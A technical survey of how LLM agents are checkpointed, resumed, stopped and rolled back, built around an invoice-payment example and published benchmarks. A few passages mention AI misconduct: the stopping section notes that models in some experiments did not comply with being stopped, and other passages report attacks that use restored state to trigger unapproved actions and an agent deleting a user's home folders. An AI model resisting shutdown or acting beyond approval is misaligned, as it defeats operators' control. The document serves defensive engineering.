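A whole-machine checkpoint saves the file system and memory of the isolated computer where the agent works, including running programs. The cloud service E2B takes one when the developer's code requests it.

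Suppose the interruption comes just after the $120 charge and the newest checkpoint dates from just before it:

| Checkpoint | What comes back | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Framework state | The conversation, the approval and a plan with the payment still to make | The agent's files, running programs and the charge number |
| Workspace state | The files from before the charge, sometimes with part of the conversation | Running programs, often the approval, and the charge number |
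| Whole machine | Files, running programs and any conversation stored on that machine | Anything the harness stores elsewhere, and the charge number |

The payment service's ledger shows the $120 charge in every case, because none of these checkpoints includes the ledger. For this task, the timing of the checkpoint matters more than its size, because a framework checkpoint taken a moment later, after the reply arrived, would have included the charge number.

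Restoring different parts of a task to different moments can also make them contradict each other. For example, if a Cline user restores the conversation to a point before the charge but keeps the current files, a note in the folder may record a payment that the conversation lists as pending.

Wu and colleagues measured how often such problems arise by running 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (1,735 runs) and restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67% of runs, the checkpoint omitted internal state that the task depended on. In 28%, all on Hermes or Cline, the restored parts came from incompatible moments. E2B had neither problem. When agents repeated the work after the checkpoint, they took a materially different path in 68% of runs.

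Only 2% of runs left an action on an outside service unrecorded, but few of the tasks used outside services. The percentages count runs at risk of failing, and an agent with a mismatched file might still notice the mismatch and finish the task.

### A resume that charges twice

Suppose a developer builds the invoice task in LangGraph with four steps: approval, payment, ticket and email. The payment step charges the card and then fetches a receipt.

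1. A manager approves the payment. LangGraph saves a checkpoint with the payment step next in line.
2. The payment step sends the charge, and the service takes the $120.
3. The harness crashes while fetching the receipt. The newest checkpoint still has the payment step next in line.
4. The operator resumes the run. LangGraph loads that checkpoint and starts the payment step from its first line.
5. The step charges the card again. Unless both requests carry the same idempotency key, the customer has now paid $240.

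LangGraph is working as designed here. LangChain, the company that develops it, says that a resumed workflow does not continue from the line where it stopped, and tells developers to wrap side effects in separate units. Moving the receipt into its own step would shorten the time in which a crash could lead to a second charge, but the harness could still crash between the charge and the next save.

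A planned pause can also cause an action to run twice. When a LangGraph step pauses to ask a person a question, the whole step starts over once they answer. A step that charges a card and then asks a manager "Shall I email finance?" would charge the card again after the manager clicks yes. LangChain therefore advises developers to place such actions after the question.

Marking the payment as done before making it doesn't close the gap. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. In every test, they caused a failure between the action and the save. Acting first went wrong in 90 workflows and saving first in 93. The order determines the type of error. Acting first risks charging the customer twice, while saving first risks recording the invoice as paid without ever charging the customer.

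*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent systems with more elaborate recovery software and concludes that all of them still need to reconcile their records with what outside services have already done.

### What a correct resume requires

Developers can still demand that a product not repeat work it has recorded as finished. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, turned such demands into a contract with six requirements:

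- A resumed run continues from the last recorded state, or from a state rebuilt from the record alone.
- Each side effect happens at most once, however many crashes and resumes occur.
- If a person deliberately returns to an approval and answers differently, the new branch follows the new answer.
- The product refuses to save malformed state.
- One approval lets the run proceed once, and a repeated copy of it has no effect.
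- Identical saved records always lead to the same decision about which steps to skip.

A product that refused to resume any run would satisfy all six requirements, so Khan also requires that runs can eventually finish. The contract relies on idempotency keys to handle a charge whose confirmation never arrives, because a checkpoint cannot record an outcome the harness never received.

The requirements to follow a changed decision and to ignore a repeated one can conflict. Suppose "approve" arrives twice for the same payment. The second message may be an accidental copy, which the product should ignore, or a deliberate request for a new branch, which it should carry out. If the two messages are identical, the product has to treat both cases alike and will get one wrong. Choosing at random would still produce the wrong result at least half the time in one of the cases. The contract therefore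 requires a marker that distinguishes a retry from a new decision.

Khan wrote the six requirements as a formal model and used a model checker to explore every state the model can reach. The checker found no violation, even in a version with 7.4 million states, and a separate machine-checked proof covers models of any size. The requirements are therefore compatible with one another. Khan ran separate tests to find out whether real products meet them.

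### How five products behaved

The tests used product versions current in July 2026. Simple scripted tasks replaced the language model so that every result was repeatable. The most important tests counted side effects in a ledger outside the product.

| Product | Behavior |
|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Repeated finished work after a crash, though not after a planned pause; ignored a changed answer; saved malformed data without warning |
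| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated finished work after a crash |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed with one way of pausing; with another, repeated the code before the pause |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed the few tests that applied to it |

After a planned pause, LangGraph did not repeat steps that had finished before the pause, though it does rerun earlier code inside the paused step, as described above. After a crash, it repeated a task whose result was already in storage, which contradicts LangChain's documentation. Khan killed the process after each of the four saves that came before the end of a short run, and LangGraph reran finished work every time.

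CrewAI's fault is harder to notice. Its developers state that a restored run continues "without re-running completed work". In the test, a finished step ran again, but CrewAI had rebuilt its internal state from the initial values, so its counter showed the correct total. In the invoice task, CrewAI's records would show one payment of $120 when the customer had made two.

LlamaIndex behaved as documented. According to its *durable workflows* documentation page, completed steps do not run again, but a step interrupted midway restarts from the beginning, so its side effects must be safe to repeat. Khan classes this as a divergence from the contract because the documentation warns developers about it. Someone who moves a payment workflow from one product to another could still miss the difference.

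LangGraph can also run an approved action more than once. When two programs answered the same waiting approval at almost the same moment, both went ahead in all ten trials. With 16 programs, the action happened 16 times. The risk lasts as long as the approved step takes to run, and a second copy of an approval had no effect if it arrived after the run had finished. If a manager double-clicks "approve" and two web servers each handle one click, the customer may pay twice. Khan's repair claims the approval in a shared database before the step starts. In every trial, it let one program proceed and blocked the other.

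Waiting for a person's answer was reliable in all three products that support it. When Khan killed a waiting process, the pending question survived and the approved action later happened once.

These results are for particular versions, and LangGraph has since been updated. They also don't measure how often the faults occur in practice. A better model is unlikely to help. When two Claude models replaced the scripted tasks, LangGraph ignored the changed answer in all 80 runs.

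### Why a repeated request can look new

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks in March 2026, four of which are also among Wu and colleagues' 12 systems. It found that none enforces exactly-once execution at the tool boundary, where a request leaves for an outside service. The survey draws on bug reports and documentation, so it is weaker evidence about any single product than Khan's tests. But its finding is consistent with those tests, because a product that skips finished steps can still repeat a call that was under way when it crashed.

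This problem is worse for agents than for ordinary software, because a model that rewrites its request may give it a new reference number, much as the model in Trofimov and Novikov's pilot changed its labels. Zheng and colleagues tested this with one model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejects repeated reference numbers. All ten runs that went back to a checkpoint after making a transfer made a second one, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

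The proposed remedy is to record every irreversible action and have a second model compare each new request with that record. If the intent is the same, the agent gets the old reply. If it differs, the software blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch. This system had not yet been built, and the comparing model could itself make mistakes.

Both research teams also showed that attackers can exploit restored state to make an agent take actions that nobody approved. Access to a rollback feature should therefore be controlled as carefully as access to payments.

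### Agents that look before they act

An agent can partly make up for a poor checkpoint by checking what already exists before it acts. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 362 office tasks that began with leftovers from earlier work, such as half-finished, outdated or conflicting entries. On tasks that required resuming an interrupted workflow, success ranged from 17% to 90%. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap largely to whether the agent inspected the existing entries before acting. Claude models did much better on these tasks than GPT models.

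Most models completed 90% to 100% of the tasks where the work was already done or the main risk was creating a duplicate. Tasks where earlier work had left something incorrect were much harder. One of these required the agent to remove an outdated entry, create the correct one and add a calendar event. No model completed more than about 17% of tasks of this kind, and many stopped partway through. A resumed invoice agent would probably notice that a ticket already exists, but might not replace one that shows the wrong amount. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best overall, though several newer models have since overtaken it.

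### When the user changes the request

So far the task has stayed the same. Users also interrupt agents to change it, and then continuing exactly as before is a mistake.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a benchmark for interrupted tasks. It is based on 165 web tasks, such as shopping or finding a route on a map. A model rewrote each task's request in three ways. The first version omits a detail that the user adds later, the second contains a mistake that the user corrects, and the third includes an unnecessary condition that the user retracts. In every version, the user's messages together amount to the original request, so the original answer key still applies.

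The testers let each agent carry out the first message to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run up to 60% of that count, inserted the user's update and let the agent continue. The table gives the share of tasks completed correctly, with the share for runs that never received the update in brackets:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
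| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Every model used the updates, and most successes came within ten actions of the interruption. Zou and colleagues conclude that interruptions remain difficult even for strong models. The table alone cannot establish that, because it has no runs in which the agent received the complete request at the start. Some failures may come from the web tasks rather than the interruptions.

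Interruptions can cause errors when an agent acknowledges a change but doesn't apply it. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. The agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

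The timing of an update may matter too. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths through. Zou and colleagues report that weaker models do worse with late updates, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical published figures at three of the four positions, which looks like a copying error.

These updates never invalidated work the agent had already finished. If the user says after a $120 charge that the amount should have been $100, the agent has to refund $20 as well as change its plan, which is harder than anything in the benchmark.

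### When another task comes first

An interruption can also leave the original request unchanged. Between the charge and the ticket, someone might urgently ask the invoice agent to look up another customer's balance. The agent should look up the balance and then open the ticket for the first customer. Unlike with a revised request, where it must drop part of its original goal, the agent must keep the whole goal here and avoid mixing up the two customers.

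In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied interrupted tasks in simulated buildings. An agent might have to visit a refrigerator and then a book, and receive an urgent task in between. After the urgent task, it goes from its current position to the next unfinished goal. It only has to keep track of its progress through the list, and need not return to its old position or route.

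An agent's overall success rate can hide how poorly it resumes a task. In one set of tests with a single interruption, the researchers' method reached 51.7% of all goals and a rival method reached 49.6%, but the rival did better on the first goal after the interruption, by 56.1% to 49.0%. When the old task resumes, the benchmark repeats the next instruction, a reminder that an office agent may not get. The benchmark therefore tests whether the agent can find its way from a new position, not whether it remembers what it was doing.

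### When the world has changed

Suppose the invoice run pauses overnight before the charge, waiting for approval, and the customer pays by bank transfer that evening. In the morning the manager approves the charge and the harness restores every detail of the run correctly, but the agent then charges the card and the customer pays twice.

In 11% of Wu and colleagues' runs, something relevant to the task but outside the checkpoint had changed by the time of the restore. None of the 12 systems had a general way to recheck this outside information. LangChain leaves the rechecking to developers, telling them to reread prices, stock levels and policies after a long pause, before the agent changes anything.

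A resumed agent should still restore the record of its own actions exactly, because if it forgets that it charged a customer on Monday, it may charge them again on Tuesday. The unpaid balance it saw on Monday, however, may be out of date by Tuesday. Whether an approval still holds depends on both the record of what was approved and the current situation. If a manager approved a $120 charge for an unpaid invoice, that approval should lapse if the amount changes or the customer pays some other way.

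An agent resuming a task does better to correct only what has changed in its saved state. Discarding the state and working everything out again would also avoid outdated facts, but it would lose the record of past actions. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) describes a case where the correct folder for a delivery changed without notice. GPT-5.5 later rechecked the evidence, replaced the folder in its notes and kept five other details that were still valid. The corrected notes then served for five more deliveries. This is a single illustrative case, so it doesn't show how often agents manage such a repair.

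It is also unclear how much fresh information helps by itself. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) gave agents outdated observations on 65 tasks and then refreshed the observations. The refresh raised the success rate by about 14 percentage points compared with no refresh, but a refresh with its content removed raised it by about 11. The three-point difference could easily be chance, so much of the benefit may have come from making the agent stop and reconsider.

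A harness can also monitor for changes. In one setup tested in *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), the harness adds an alert to the conversation when a file changes after the agent has read it, and leaves the correction to the agent. This works for files the harness can monitor, but finding out about a customer's bank transfer would require a notice from the bank or a new lookup.

Saved notes can also become false during an interruption if their meaning depends on outside circumstances. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 such expressions in their runs, including 222 uses of "now". If the invoice agent saves "payment due today" on Friday and resumes on Monday, the note will be wrong, but a note giving the due date would still be correct.

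## Stopping a task and undoing its effects

An interrupted run is supposed to continue, but an operator may also end a run permanently. Suppose an operator stops the invoice agent just after the payment service takes the $120, before the agent has created a ticket or emailed finance. The operator needs to know whether the run has stopped, what effects it left, and whether anyone can correct them. Each question needs its own test, because a harness can stop instantly and still leave a charge that nobody knows about.

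### Whether the run has stopped

A stop command first makes the harness stop prompting the model, but other parts of the system may keep running. A request that has already left the harness can still take effect, like the late writes in Limbo. The agent may have started sub-agents to do parts of the work, and these may have their own connections to the tools. A program that the agent launched in a terminal can also keep running after the run ends. In some experiments, models have not complied with being stopped, so the harness has to enforce the stop rather than rely on the model to cooperate.

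OpenAI is one of the few developers that publish how long stopping takes. According to its *Control Room*, a central system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers all the company's research workloads in which models generate output, including agents that run during training and evaluation. If the system goes down, model output is supposed to stop as well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's wider set of safeguards, which includes this control, isolated test environments and monitoring.

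The 35 seconds start with the decision to stop, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. They end when the model's output stops, but a request sent just before that may take effect later. In a small task, an agent that needs five seconds per step could charge the customer, open the ticket and email finance within the 35 seconds. A test of the invoice system should therefore record three times: when the operator gave the command, when the model last produced output, and when the last change appeared in any service.

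### What a stopped run leaves behind

The tester should repeat the stop at several points in the task, since each point leaves different remains. After a stop between the charge and the ticket, these are the main things to check:

| What may remain | Example in the invoice task | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A request in progress | The ticket request left the harness just before the stop | Search the ticket database now, and again after the longest delay the service allows |
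| A working sub-agent | A second agent is still writing the email to finance | List the running programs and watch for new tool calls |
| A lock | The invoice is still reserved for the stopped run | Try to open the invoice for editing from another account |
| A half-written file | The payment log has a line with an amount but no charge number | Compare the file with the copy from before the run |
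| An account of the unfinished work | Finance needs to know that the customer has paid | Compare the account with the payment, ticket and mail services |

A lock is a marker that reserves a record or file for one program, so two programs cannot change it at once. If the program stops without removing the lock, other programs remain blocked. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, found reports from users of coding agents who could resume a session only after deleting leftover locks by hand.

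The account of unfinished work is the easiest of these to forget. After an abrupt stop, the model cannot write a final report, so the harness has to compile one from its own log. A useful report might read: "Charged $120 at 10:02, charge number 8841. Requested a ticket at 10:03, no reply. Did not email finance." If this matches the services' records, the task failed but was reported accurately. A report containing only "task cancelled" would be true, but a reader could easily assume that the customer had not paid.

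Some harnesses also offer a gentler stop, which lets the current tool call finish before the run ends. This makes the log more likely to contain the charge number. It also gives a harmful action time to complete, so an operator who sees the agent charging the wrong customer would want the abrupt stop. A tester should try both kinds of stop.

### Restoring the agent's files

How an agent's changes can be corrected depends on where they were made. Rollback returns the agent's own files and settings to an earlier version. It works only where the operator controls every copy of the data, which is true of a working folder but not of a customer's bank account. Compensation offsets a change in an outside service with a new action, such as a refund after a charge.

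Even a working folder is harder to restore than it looks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, scripted five runs in which an agent takes a bad step, rolled each one back, and checked whether the work could continue. They compared their own system, Cordon, with commands from Git, the program that most software developers use to keep old versions of files:

| Method | Differences left (median) | Work could continue | Rollback time (median) |
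|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 trials | 4 ms |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 | 11 ms |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 | 12 ms |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 | 22 ms |

The first two Git methods restore only files that Git already tracks, so files the bad step created stayed in the folder. Adding the "clean" command deleted those files, but this method still failed in the scenario where the bad step changed file permissions, because Git does not normally record permissions in full.

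Cordon avoids the problem by never letting the agent write to the real folder during the task. The agent works on a separate version, which Chen and colleagues call shadow state, and sees its own changes there. If the task succeeds, Cordon copies the approved changes into the real folder, and if it fails, Cordon discards the shadow version. Cordon does most of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong, so the whole sequence of failing, rolling back and checking took longer than with Git (179 ms against 100 to 111 ms). The difference is small next to a model call that takes seconds. Chen and colleagues chose the five scenarios themselves, so the table is better evidence of what Git misses than of how often those misses matter.

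Rollback can also remove too much or too little. Hapuarachchi describes a user of the coding agent Aider who ran its undo command on a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another coding agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but left its sub-agents' edits in place. A rollback test should therefore have a person and a sub-agent edit separate files during the run, then check that rollback keeps the person's edits and removes the sub-agent's.

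### Working through a saga

For outside effects, the standard method comes from databases. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into steps that each take effect immediately and pairs every step with a corrective action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted the idea to teams of LLM agents. If the steps are *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and their corrective actions are *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, a failure at step *j* triggers the corrective actions for the earlier steps in reverse order:

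*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, then *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The invoice task would have these pairs:

| Step | Corrective action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁: charge $120 | *C*₁: refund $120 | Two entries on the customer's statement, and perhaps a fee |
| *T*₂: open the ticket | *C*₂: close it with an explanation | A closed ticket in the history |
| *T*₃: email finance | *C*₃: email a correction | Both emails, and whatever finance did in between |

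Suppose the charge and the ticket succeed but the mail service permanently rejects the email. The saga closes the ticket and then refunds the $120, working in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the refund came first, an open ticket would briefly record a payment that the customer had already got back. In the original example, where the operator stops the run between the charge and the ticket, the only corrective action is the refund.

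The formula assumes that step *j* had no effect, which may be false if the reply was lost. If the ticket request times out, the saga refunds the customer, and the ticket service then carries out the delayed request, finance is left with an open ticket for a refunded payment. The harness must either settle the outcome of the failed step before compensating, or include that step's corrective action and check that it is safe to run when there is nothing to correct.

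Corrective actions can fail too. The reply to a refund request can be lost, just as the reply to a charge can, so the refund also needs an idempotency key. It requires information from the original step as well. In their travel-booking example, Chang and Geng save confirmation numbers, prices, cancellation rules and deadlines, and the dependencies between bookings. An invoice agent that resumes from a checkpoint that lacks the charge number may be unable to identify which payment to refund.

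Even a perfect refund does not erase the charge. The customer was without the $120 for a while, so another payment may have bounced, and the ledger correctly shows two transactions instead of none. Chang and Geng's hotel and flight cancellations may also incur a fee. A second email can correct the first, but if finance has already shipped the goods or closed the month's accounts, those actions will need fixing too.

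Undoing completed steps is also sometimes the wrong choice. If the customer owed the $120 and the operator stopped the run for server maintenance, a refund would leave the invoice unpaid and someone would have to charge the card again. Opening the ticket and emailing finance by hand would be better. If the operator stopped the run because the agent had charged the wrong customer, the refund is right. The services are in the same state in both cases, so the harness cannot choose from that state alone and needs a rule or a person's decision.

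The *SagaLLM* experiments test models of early 2025 on planning problems, so they do not show how well agents carry out such corrections. Cancelling a line in a plan is much easier than recovering money that has left an account. In one problem, a family must coordinate airport pickups and a Thanksgiving dinner, and one flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan sent the host out while the turkey was in the oven, although the instructions said that someone had to stay at home. Chang and Geng's remedy saves each person's last position and the active constraints outside the conversation, then cancels and rebuilds the affected part of the schedule.

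### Holding back what nobody can undo

Since nobody can unsend an email, a safer design delays it until the rest of the task has succeeded. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, built this into a layer between the agent and its tools. A developer writes a short adapter for each tool, stating what the tool changes and which of three classes the change belongs to:

- Reversible changes, such as a hotel reservation, happen immediately. If the task fails, Atomix cancels them in reverse order.
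- Bufferable changes, such as writing a local file, wait until the task succeeds. If it fails, Atomix discards them.
- Irreversible changes, such as an email or a bank transfer, also wait, and Atomix never attempts to undo them.

Atomix also waits to commit a task's results, or make them final, until no earlier task can still change the same records. In the invoice task, the charge has to happen immediately because the ticket cites the charge number, but the email can wait. If the operator stops the run after the charge, the layer refunds the customer and finance never receives a message. The delay complicates the agent's final report, because a truthful report has to wait for the commit, and until then the agent knows only that the email is queued.

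Mohammadi and colleagues tested the delay with a real mail and web endpoint. They made tasks fail for five reasons, such as a broken tool or a timeout, 100 times each, and counted how often an email from a failed task went out anyway:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with corrective actions | 400 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong class | 300 |
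| Atomix | 0 |

Every method delivered all 500 emails from tasks that succeeded, so Atomix did not get its zero by blocking everything. Two older techniques also scored zero once the researchers adapted them to the mail tool. One of them, try-confirm-cancel, reserves an action and later confirms or cancels it. Atomix's main advantage over these techniques is convenience, since it needs 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 to 50. The fourth row shows that a developer who puts one tool in the wrong class loses much of the protection.

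The same researchers injected faults into 30% of tool calls in the retail tasks of τ-bench. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leftover or duplicate effects. Most of the alternatives, including the saga, finished at most two. Replay from a checkpoint finished 16, practically a tie, so the argument for choosing Atomix over replay depends on the emails. The measure counts every unfinished task as a failure, even if a saga refunded everything and stopped, which might satisfy an operator. The agent used GPT-4.1, which is several generations old, and the researchers wrote the competing methods themselves.

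Cordon holds outside actions in a similar queue, called an outbox, and has explicit rules for crashes. If the system crashes before any command has run, Cordon cancels the task. If some commands have run and the record is incomplete, a person has to review it. Actions still in the outbox stay there. Cordon does not resend an action that has already left unless it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Under this rule, the invoice agent would sometimes fail to email finance, but it would not send the email twice.

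Chen and colleagues also ran 45 tasks built to end in a harmful action, such as passing on a secret or deleting many files. Cordon intercepted all 45 before the action took effect, while stand-ins for existing defences intercepted 14. These tasks test whether the queue gives a checker time to detect the harm in advance, and the developers designed them around the risks Cordon checks for. On ordinary benchmark tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

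A queue does not solve every case. If a task has to send two emails and the second fails permanently after the first has gone out, Atomix can only record what happened. Neither system controls tool calls that bypass it. The Atomix prototype runs as a single program, and its developers do not claim that it survives crashes without duplicates.

### What users report about recovery

Atomix and Cordon have been tested by their own developers. Hapuarachchi searched public sources up to 9 November 2026 for evidence from ordinary use. The study covers 50 systems: 12 open-source platforms for long-running agents, 26 coding agents such as Gemini CLI and OpenCode, and 12 research systems, including Atomix. For each system, it records the strongest evidence for each of eight recovery mechanisms, on a scale from a mention in the documentation to a report by an identifiable user who relied on the mechanism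 in real work.

There were 128 such real-use reports, all from the 38 platforms and coding agents. In 19 of them the run recovered fully, in 54 partially, and in 45 not at all. The other 10 were unclear. The results differed a great deal by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Real-use reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
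| Trace logs | 25 | 7 |
| Retries, validation checks and sandboxes | 39 | 3 |
| Compensation of outside effects | 0 | 0 |

Of the 27 reports on resuming, 13 describe a partial recovery and 13 a failure. Some resumed sessions had lost their settings. Human approval failed in nine cases. In one, a Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" when a software package got stuck installing, and the agent then deleted the user's home folders. Trace logs were the only mechanism with no failures. A log has fewer ways to fail than a rollback because it only helps a person find and repair what went wrong, and doesn't restore anything itself.

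Nobody knows how many attempts lie behind the 128 reports, so they can't give a failure rate or show that resuming works once in 27 attempts. For 98 of the reports, the only evidence from users is on GitHub, where people file an issue when something breaks. If a product resumes 100,000 sessions and 50 go wrong, the public record may contain several complaints and no mention of the other 99,950. The study also counts at most one report for each combination of product and mechanism, so a feature that thousands of people use every day counts as much as one that a single person tried.

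The reports do show that recovery features fail in real work across many products, and how they fail. The finding on compensation is less exposed to this bias because it rests on what the products offer, not on who complained. None of the 38 platforms and coding agents offered a way to reverse an agent's actions in outside services. Two of them, Langflow and Letta, clean up their own records when a later step fails, but that would not, for example, refund a customer. Six of the 12 research systems document compensation and three have measured it, but for 11 of the 12, Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone operating them. The twelfth, AgentScope, is a general framework for building agents, and the evidence of its use comes from its vendor.

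The search was limited, so it may have missed features that exist. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, classified the evidence independently and chose the same level in 298 of 400 cases. AI agents then resolved the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label, but no second person did. Hapuarachchi also discloses co-writing one of the research systems, a tool for compensation.

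### When only one agent stops

In a team of agents, one agent may crash while the others keep working. Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested this in *MA-Mesh* by giving each agent a 30% chance of being killed during a task. They ensured that every run lost or disrupted at least one agent. A killed agent returned nothing to the others.

MA-Mesh attaches a small supervising program to each agent. If an agent does not answer within a time limit, or if other agents' supervisors repeatedly reject its work, a separate "meta-agent" creates a replacement with a revised description of the same role. The other agents do not have to start again.

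On tasks that required writing a desktop application, MA-Mesh's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 71.1% when agents stopped working. The accuracy of MetaGPT, in which agents play fixed roles such as architect and engineer, fell from 70.5% to 7.4%. Adding MA-Mesh's supervisors to MetaGPT raised the 7.4% to 66.9%. The method of challengers and inspectors, which had worked well against wrong messages in earlier research, reached 4.5%, probably because correcting messages does not help when an agent sends none.

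MA-Mesh scored between 66% and 69% at kill rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, slightly below its 71% at a rate of 30%, so differences of a few points are probably noise. All the main tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. The supervisors detected every killed agent, but dead agents are easy to detect because they always exceed the time limit. The tests also assume that the supervisors and the meta-agent survive.

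More importantly for the invoice task, the score measures only whether the team produced a correct result. Writing an application in a test folder has no outside effects, so a replacement can safely redo its predecessor's work. But if the payment agent stops running just after charging the card, a replacement told only its role may charge the customer again. A slow agent is also a risk because it may still be working when its replacement starts. A team that handles money needs a test that kills or delays the payment agent right after the charge, lets the replacement finish, and then counts the charges in the payment service's ledger.

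## Cheaper models and the cost of recovery

An operator can also change an agent's model and nothing else, usually to save money. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes ten agents that use more than one model, mostly so that a cheap one can do the mechanical steps. Two of them, SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover, also switch models when they retry a failed task. Chatbots also split work between models. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) calls this an industry standard and cites GPT-5, which answers most questions with a fast model and sends harder ones to a slower one.

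Some harnesses switch to a cheaper model automatically when the usual model is overloaded or a run has spent its budget. The cheaper model is then used on runs that are already in trouble, so its record on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do on them.

### The substitution test

A substitution test keeps the tasks, the harness and the faults the same and changes only the model. The tester then compares how often each model gets a correct result, reports that it failed, or fails without reporting it, and how much all its runs cost.

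The test needs runs with and without faults for both models, because faults can widen the gap between them, as they did between GPT-4 Turbo and Gorilla-7B in Lewandowska's experiment.

The tester should also log how many faults each agent encounters, because a model that makes more calls may encounter more of them. If one model's calls cost ten times as much as another's, a limit in dollars may suit the comparison better than allowing each model, say, 20 calls.

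*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) compares a small model with a large one on 40 tasks without injected faults. The large model's success rate was 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points higher, depending on how the agent's written instructions were worded. It cost about four cents per task, five to six times as much as the small model. The success rate does not measure how many of the small model's extra failures were silent, which is what an operator handling payments most needs to know.

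### Why price per token misleads

Providers charge for each token (a word or piece of a word) that a model reads or writes. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses illustrative prices in which the most expensive models cost about 25 times as much per token as the cheapest. The bill for a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and a weak model may need many more steps.

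*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-5-nano, which had the lowest price per token of the models tested, averaged 78 calls and 144 minutes per task, compared with 56 calls and 47 minutes for DeepSeek-V3.2. Failed runs took about four times as long as successful ones and cost 27% more.

List prices are still a reasonable first guide to actual cost. When *Switchcraft* (2026) measured the cost of tool-calling queries, the models ranked in the same order as their list prices, except for the two cheapest. Qwen-3.5-9B had a lower list price than GPT-5-nano but cost 29% more per query. Such mismatches are more likely with models that reason before answering, because providers also charge for reasoning that the customer may never see.

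A better measure divides the cost by the successes. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran general agent tasks three times each and counted a task as solved only if all three runs succeeded:

| Model | Cost per run | Solved in all three runs | Cost per task solved in all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.63 | 70.8% | $2.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.54 | 60.2% | $2.69 |
| GLM 5 Turbo | $0.11 | 57.1% | $0.58 |
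| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.05 | 48.4% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.07 | 42.2% | $0.50 |

The cheap models do much better by this measure, even DeepSeek V3.2, which uses twice as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.6. But the last column leaves out the cost of failures. Running a task three times costs $1.74 more with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 solves about 22 more of every 100 tasks in all three runs. If each task without three successes led to more than about $7.80 in further costs, Claude Opus 4.6 would be cheaper overall.

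### A formula for the cost of a task

A simple formula can include the cost of silent failures. Let *c* be the cost of one run, including tool fees and automatic checks. Let *f* be the probability of an honest failure, *s* the probability of a silent failure, and *L* the average loss from a silent failure, such as a refund and the hours that staff spend finding the mistake. The harness retries only after an honest failure, because it doesn't detect silent ones.

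1. Each run costs *c* and has a probability *s* of causing a loss *L*, so its expected cost is *c* + *sL*.
2. A second run takes place with probability *f*, a third with probability *f*², and so on.
3. The average number of runs is 1 + *f* + *f*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *f*).
4. The expected cost of a task is therefore (*c* + *sL*)/(1 − *f*).

The table applies the formula to two models with invented figures:

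| | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a run, *c* | $0.05 | $0.50 |
| Honest failures, *f* | 25% | 10% |
| Silent failures, *s* | 5% | 1% |
| Cost per task if *L* = $1 | $0.13 | $0.57 |
| Cost per task if *L* = $8.80 | $0.65 | $0.65 |
| Cost per task if *L* = $120 | $8.07 | $1.89 |

The cheaper model costs less overall as long as a silent failure costs less than $8.80. It could suit sorting newsletters, but probably not charging cards, where one duplicate charge on the invoice takes $120 from the customer.

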